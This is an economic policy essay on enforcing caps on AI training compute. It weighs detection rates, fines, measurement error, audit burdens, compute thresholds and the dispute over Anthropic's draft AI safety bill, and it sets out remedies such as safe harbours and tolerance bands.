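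Having few firms to regulate is mostly an advantage. A regulator of ten AI developers could put inspectors in every one, which would be impractical for trucking companies because there are so many. But the regulator would learn slowly whether its system worked. EPA regulated 3,236 units in 2023, according to its *Progress Report*, so one year of data is enough to estimate how often they fail to comply. If ten developers had no detected violations for ten years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent per developer per year, or about one violation every three years among the ten. It could be higher still if the regulator had missed any violations.

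The Acid Rain Program can largely repair a violation by deducting the excess emissions from the next year's allowances, because avoiding a ton next year prevents about as much damage as emitting a ton this year causes. A regulator could do the same with a cap on research compute. A firm that used 18 percent of its fleet for capability research under a 15 percent cap might have to stay at or below 12 percent the following year. But the firm would keep any lead it gained from the extra research, so the deduction should be larger than the excess.

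A developer can't make up for a forbidden run by training a smaller model the next year, because the model from the forbidden run would still exist. This also means the regulator has to check more often than EPA, which can wait until the year is over to compare a plant's emissions with its allowances. A large developer can finish a forbidden run within a month, and by the end of the year it could have used the resulting model to train a successor.

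## What enforcement costs developers who obey

Frequent checks burden every developer, including those that never break the limit. An honest firm gives up the research that the limit forbids, pays for logs and audits, shows its secrets to outsiders, and waits while officials approve or classify its work. It may also drop lawful research because it fears a mistaken penalty. These burdens also affect enforcement, because the heavier they are, the more a firm gains by cheating.

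### The research a limit forbids

The research that limits forbid is probably the largest cost, and the only one lawmakers intend. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that slowing AI research could sacrifice economic growth and new cures for disease. Nobody can reliably put a value on a cure that doesn't exist yet, but a developer's own loss is easier to estimate. If each doubling of training compute is worth $2 billion to the hypothetical firm, a limit that cuts its planned training run to a tenth of the compute would cost it about $6.6 billion.

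A cap on the share of compute used for research can cost less, because the freed chips can earn money. A developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute, roughly Anthropic's recent rate, might have to move 45 percent of its chips from research to serving customers. If customers would pay $18 billion for that compute and the firm values it 20 percent more as research, the firm loses $3.6 billion a year. The 20 percent premium is invented, since Gan's reading of Anthropic's filing implies only that the premium is above zero. The loss would grow if every developer moved its chips at once and prices fell.

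*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also considers a hard cap on internal research compute less harmful than token taxes, data centre moratoriums or six-month pauses in training. The Institute for Progress thinks that under its narrower, conditional rule, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. It adds that no measure should systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies. A poorly enforced cap would disadvantage them, because the honest firm would give up its $3.6 billion while a cheating rival gave up nothing.

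Developers who obey a domestic limit would also lose ground to foreign rivals it doesn't cover. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. American developers would therefore lose ground gradually, and the government would have some time to relax the limit if China didn't adopt one.

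### Records, audits and secrets

Paying people to keep and check records is a small expense for a large developer. Fifty engineers and auditors at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.05 percent of a $40 billion compute bill. Technical overhead could cost far more. In a small test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, making training exactly repeatable added 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the computing. If that overhead applied to two-thirds of the same bill, it would cost between $420 million and $2.2 billion a year. A regulator that wants to spare honest firms should therefore focus more on limiting the extra computing that auditors' tests require than on limiting the number of auditors.

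Auditors also see things that a developer normally hides, such as code, training methods and customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes letting outside evaluators publish their criticisms but not copy, keep or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Evaluators with privileged access would also need security appropriate to that access. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, since a firm can shut them down and wipe their memory afterwards. It warns that careless use of network taps could expose users' conversations.

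Even good security leaves some risk. If an audit adds a 1 percent chance each year that a rival obtains a method worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year, more than twice the salaries above. The 1 percent and the $5 billion are invented, but the example shows why a developer might object to an audit that costs it almost nothing in staff time. The objection is weaker at a firm where hundreds of employees could already leak its methods, because a few auditors add little to that risk.

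### Waiting for permission

If a developer reserves 100,000 H100s for a run and an official takes 30 days to approve it, the idle chips waste about $144 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The developer can avoid most of that loss by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime or by applying before it needs them. But it can't recover the lost month of progress, which, at the earlier value of $400 million, costs more than leaving the chips idle would.

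For a small developer, waiting for approval may cost more than the training itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, a threshold that takes only about $11,000 of computing to reach. An employer could easily pay a researcher more than that during a month's wait for an answer.

Unplanned stops are harder to prepare for. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should have a formal power to stop a model first, and that the developer should then be able to challenge the order quickly in court. He thinks the improvised suspension damaged relations with American allies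 and the reputation of American technology. A training limit would need a similarly fast appeal, because even a firm that wins loses the time the appeal took.

### Why a careful firm stays below the limit

Measurement errors can make a developer give up research that the law allows. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, gives the standard account of this effect. It describes a firm that must decide how far to take an activity without knowing exactly where a court will set the legal limit.

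Let x be the compute that the firm uses, B(x) its benefit, p(x) the chance that the regulator penalises it, and F the fine. The firm expects to end up with B(x) − p(x)F, and does best where

B′(x) = p′(x)F

It keeps adding compute until the benefit of a little more equals the extra risk of a penalty multiplied by the fine.

Uncertainty has two opposing effects on the firm's compliance. The chance of escaping punishment weakens its reason to obey, as in Becker's theory. But using less compute also makes a penalty less likely, which gives the firm a reason to overcomply by using less than the limit allows. Calfee and Craswell point out that this second effect was typically missing from earlier models, in which the chance of punishment depended only on the authorities' efforts. Overcompliance is more likely when the penalty for a slight violation is large. A firm can overcomply even when errors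 favour it as often as they hurt it, and a firm that dislikes risk overcomplies more.

The same reasoning applies when everyone knows the limit but the regulator measures compute imperfectly. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and any estimate above it brings a flat fine of $8 billion. The regulator measures every declared run, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the limit. About a third of its estimates are off by more than that.

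A firm that intends to obey, and gains $2 billion from each doubling of compute, would use only about 79 percent of its allowance. Using another 1 percent of the allowance would be worth about $36 million, but would raise the firm's expected fine by as much. Leaving a fifth of the allowance unused costs the firm about $670 million in lost research, and the firm still has a 2 percent chance of a wrongful fine.

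| Measurement error | Fine | Share of allowance used | Value of lawful research given up | Chance of a wrongful fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 billion | 79% | $670 million | 1.9% |
| 10% | $2.5 billion | 85% | $460 million | 7.1% |
| 2% | $8 billion | 94% | $170 million | 0.2% |
| 2% | $2.5 billion | 95% | $140 million | 0.9% |

Better measurement helps much more than a smaller fine. Cutting the fine to $2.5 billion recovers about $210 million of research, but the firm moves closer to the limit and its chance of a wrongful fine nearly quadruples. Cutting measurement error to 2 percent recovers about $500 million and makes wrongful fines rarer.

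The fine in the first row is also wrong for this firm. A regulator needs $8 billion to deter a hidden run that it would discover only a quarter of the time, but it measures every declared run. Calfee and Craswell accept dividing by the probability of punishment when someone has only two choices, such as whether to commit a murder. A firm deciding whether to train a model in secret faces much the same kind of choice. When a firm is choosing how close to get to a limit, they find that the right multiplier can be much smaller, sometimes less than one. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) reaches a similar conclusion about two of the penalty systems it compares. The law should therefore keep the largest fines for undeclared compute and false records, and set much smaller ones for an overshoot that appears in the firm's own log.

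A fine that starts at zero and rises with the excess removes the sudden loss at the limit. In the example, a charge of $58 million for each percent over the limit would lead the firm to use its whole allowance. The charge is twice what an extra percent is worth to the firm because, at the limit, only half of the regulator's estimates are high enough to trigger a fine. But the firm would then pay an average of $230 million a run even though it never exceeded the limit.

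Calfee and Craswell describe a rule that would fix this by paying people who do better than the standard requires and charging those who do worse. They think its main drawback is that everyone would have to be brought to court. That would hardly matter for AI developers, who would already be filing regular reports. Under a cap on total research compute, the regulator could subtract any measured excess from the firm's next allowance and add any measured shortfall. If the errors in 26 fortnightly reports were independent, a 10 percent error in each would shrink to about 2 percent over the year. Averaging wouldn't correct a method that always overestimates. The rule also wouldn't suit a cap on single runs.

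Whether some research is allowed depends on how officials classify it rather than on how much compute it uses. A firm may therefore drop a lawful project because an auditor could call it capability research, and more accurate compute measurements would not prevent this.

### Which developers the rule covers

The burden of a rule depends heavily on its threshold because some compliance costs are almost as high for small developers as for large ones. The table compares a hypothetical compliance cost of $1 million with the computing cost of one training run at each threshold, assuming H100s that run at half their peak speed and cost $2 per GPU-hour.

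| Threshold (FLOP) | Computing cost of one run | Compliance cost relative to the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $11,000 | About 90 times |
| 10^24 | $1.1 million | 90% |
| 10^25 | $11 million | 9% |
| 10^26 | $110 million | 0.9% |

A sensible regulator would not require the same paperwork for the first row as for the last. Still, a firm that trains at 10^24 FLOP could spend nearly as much on compliance as on computing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers as a main advantage of compute thresholds. It recommends using the thresholds as an initial filter for closer scrutiny, because compute measures danger imprecisely.

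In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a threshold he thinks is already too low. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The bill would require testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, but would not cap compute.

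Under the framework behind the bill, a developer that crosses the compute threshold is covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that spends $11 million on a single training run would normally meet neither condition. Baker Botts attributes these tests to the framework rather than to the bill, so they would exempt such a startup only if the bill includes them too. According to CNA, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

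Sacks's word "eventually" deserves more weight than it gets in the reply. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, but not for growth in the AI market. If chips get cheaper and AI sales keep rising, ordinary software companies could meet both criteria without being near the frontier. They would be large businesses by then, so this objection is weaker than one about harm to startups. The framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, which could keep the rule narrow if the agency raises the thresholds.

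The dispute predates the bill. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using regulation to entrench itself at the expense of startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. An earlier Anthropic proposal would have set the revenue threshold at about $100 million, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports, so the later framework exempts more firms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

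An exemption that works well for disclosure could make a ban ineffective. A developer with no revenue and $900 million in annual research spending would fall outside both financial tests, yet it could afford the computing for about eight runs of 10^26 FLOP. A training limit should therefore apply to everyone, whatever their income. Revenue and spending tests are better suited to deciding who must file fortnightly logs and accept resident auditors.

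Experience with privacy law suggests that rules reaching small firms can drive out existing products and discourage new ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to businesses of almost any size. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

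Many app makers earn little from each product, so even a modest cost can make them give up. A company that trains above 10^26 FLOP won't abandon a $110 million run over $1 million in paperwork. The evidence is therefore of little use in judging a limit that affects five to ten developers, but it is a strong reason not to apply the same duties to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If a low ceiling is necessary, small operators need a cheaper way to comply, such as housing their chips in a certified data centre that keeps the records for them.

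### Publishing safety research

Safety research is the lawful work it would be worst to discourage, but auditors would struggle to separate it from capability research because most projects mix the two. A method for finding a model's errors, for example, may make the model both safer and more useful. Firms will avoid such projects if auditors are strict, and will relabel capability research as safety research if auditors are lenient.

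Under the publication rule the AI Futures Project prefers, a firm would by default publish the results and code of every job that used its safety allocation. It could withhold code that officials had exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress in capabilities became public. A firm could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to safety nonprofits.

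Even with publication, an auditor who rules on a redaction has to judge whether the hidden part would improve a model. There should be far fewer of these decisions than projects, unless firms routinely ask for redactions.

Publication could be expensive. A developer with a $40 billion annual compute bill would eventually have to spend at least 25 percent of it, or $10 billion a year, on work that competitors can read for free under the Project's rules. The initial 5 percent minimum would require $2 billion, some of which the firm would probably have spent on safety anyway. The nonprofit option has a similar cost, since the firm gives away the compute instead of the results.

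Some of the published work would also speed up AI development. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent directly to them. That would effectively double the 5 percent left for capability research under the Project's proposed minimums. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would run about 41 percent faster than with the 5 percent alone. Foreign developers could read the results too, which is one reason the Project doesn't recommend that the United States unilaterally publish all its AI research.

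Firms may keep their newest methods out of work they have to publish. The Project would therefore adjust the redaction rules until the allocation produced useful safety work without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum from 5 to 25 percent. That seems sensible, but someone has to judge both kinds of progress. A pilot could test how often auditors agree on those judgments.

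### Setting the threshold, the audits and the fine together

A legislature has to choose a threshold T, an audit rate a and a penalty F. It should look for the combination that makes this total as small as possible:

H(T, a, F) + R(T) + N(T) × A(a) + O(a, F)

H is the expected harm from violations, and R is the value of the research that the limit forbids. N is the number of developers covered, and A is the burden of audits on each one, including staff time, exposed secrets and delay. O is the value of the lawful research that developers give up for fear of error. Fines aren't in the total because they only transfer money, though a wrongful fine may be unfair enough to count as a separate harm.

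Nobody can put a number on every term, and H is especially uncertain because it includes disasters that haven't happened. But writing the terms together helps show how a choice about one affects the others. For example, if a lower threshold brings in many more developers, the same inspectors have less time for each. Detection becomes less likely, so the fine must rise, and careful firms then leave more of their allowance unused.

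The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. That money is for other work, but a training regulator with the same budget could spend $8.4 million a year on each of ten developers. If a lower threshold covered a thousand developers, the regulator would have $84,000 for each, which wouldn't pay for one full-time auditor at the salary assumed above.

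A legislature can raise a fine from $2.5 billion to $8 billion at almost no cost, while increasing the chance of detection from 25 to 80 percent takes inspectors, equipment and access. Becker's case for large, rare fines rests on this difference, and it holds only if courts make no mistakes and every offender can pay.

Neither condition holds here. The hypothetical firm can pay only $5 billion, so the last $3 billion of the $8 billion fine adds no deterrence. And the regulator's savings come at the expense of obedient firms, which use less of their allowance. In the example above, a firm facing an $8 billion fine and a 10 percent error gives up lawful research worth about $670 million. With a $2.5 billion fine and a 2 percent error, it gives up about $140 million. If better audits produced both the higher detection rate and the smaller error, they would be worth up to roughly $530 million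 per firm for each large run. That is 26 times the $20 million in salaries, though perhaps less than the technical overhead.

But audits should not necessarily be as accurate as possible. Halving the error again, from 2 to 1 percent, would save the firm only about another $60 million a run. If the extra accuracy required auditors to read every transcript or slowed all training by a few percent, it would probably cost more than it saved. For a cap on single runs, though, the regulator may need that accuracy to rule out hidden runs.

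High fines also make officials more cautious, which may make a penalty less likely. A regulator that knows a mistake could cost an innocent firm $8 billion may demand so much proof that it rarely acts.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Several remedies can lower these costs, but a dishonest firm could exploit each of them.

| Remedy | What an honest firm saves | How a dishonest firm could exploit it |
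|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Fear of a later recalculation | Choosing work that the official method undercounts |
| Advance ruling | Fear of a wrong classification | Describing a project misleadingly |
| Tolerance band | Unused allowance | Treating the band as extra allowance |
| Exemption | Most of the compliance cost | Splitting or relabelling work to qualify |
| Regulator-funded audits | Auditors' fees | Withholding cooperation to waste public money |

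A safe harbour would protect a firm that had measured its compute by a published method, even if a better method later gave a higher number. Firms would then have much less reason to stay far below the limit, and the protection would cost the regulator little once the method exists. It should cover only honest measurement. Anthropic's framework would also limit the protection developers get from compliance, since complying with a federal regime would not shield them from liability under state law.

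Advance rulings are better for questions about classification. A firm would describe a project before starting it, and the regulator would say whether it counted as capability research. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. An AI developer might likewise prefer a strict answer before a project starts to a possible fine afterwards. The ruling would bind the regulator only if the firm had described the project truthfully, and publishing a summary would let other firms rely on it too.

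Waiting for a ruling can easily delay a project, so the regulator should have a deadline of perhaps ten working days. If it misses the deadline, a small project could go ahead without risk of punishment until the ruling arrives. A large run shouldn't receive automatic approval, because a firm could flood the regulator with requests and start the run when the deadline passed.

A tolerance band lets the regulator ignore small measured excesses. With a 10 percent measurement error and a flat $8 billion fine, a band of 10 percent above the limit would raise the firm's use from 79 to 89 percent of its allowance. A band of about 22 percent would lead it to use the full allowance. But if the fine were $2.5 billion, the 22 percent band would make it profitable to aim about 6 percent over the limit. Calfee and Craswell similarly find that moving a legal standard usually moves behaviour in the same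 direction, but by less. The band should therefore shrink as measurements improve, and it shouldn't protect a firm whose own plans show that it meant to exceed the limit.

Exemptions save qualifying developers the most, because they remove nearly all the paperwork. They work best when the regulator can check eligibility from outside, for example by counting the chips in a university's cluster. If an exemption depends on a project's purpose, the regulator again has to classify research. For small developers, a short declaration and occasional random inspections may be safer than a complete exemption, because they keep the chips in the registry with little work for the developer.

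Regulator-funded audits could save developers money and also reduce the pressure on evaluators to be lenient. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objects that the draft doesn't require evaluators to have a government licence. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Cheap, lenient audits may save an honest firm money, but they also weaken detection, which pushes up the fines that the firm risks.

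Anthropic's framework suggested funding evaluators with government or pooled money, possibly licensing them, and randomly assigning the best-rated ones in high-stakes cases. A levy based on each developer's compute could pay for this while charging small firms less than large ones. The levy would cover the evaluators' fees, but developers would still bear the cost of their staff's time, any slowdown in training, and the risk of a leak.
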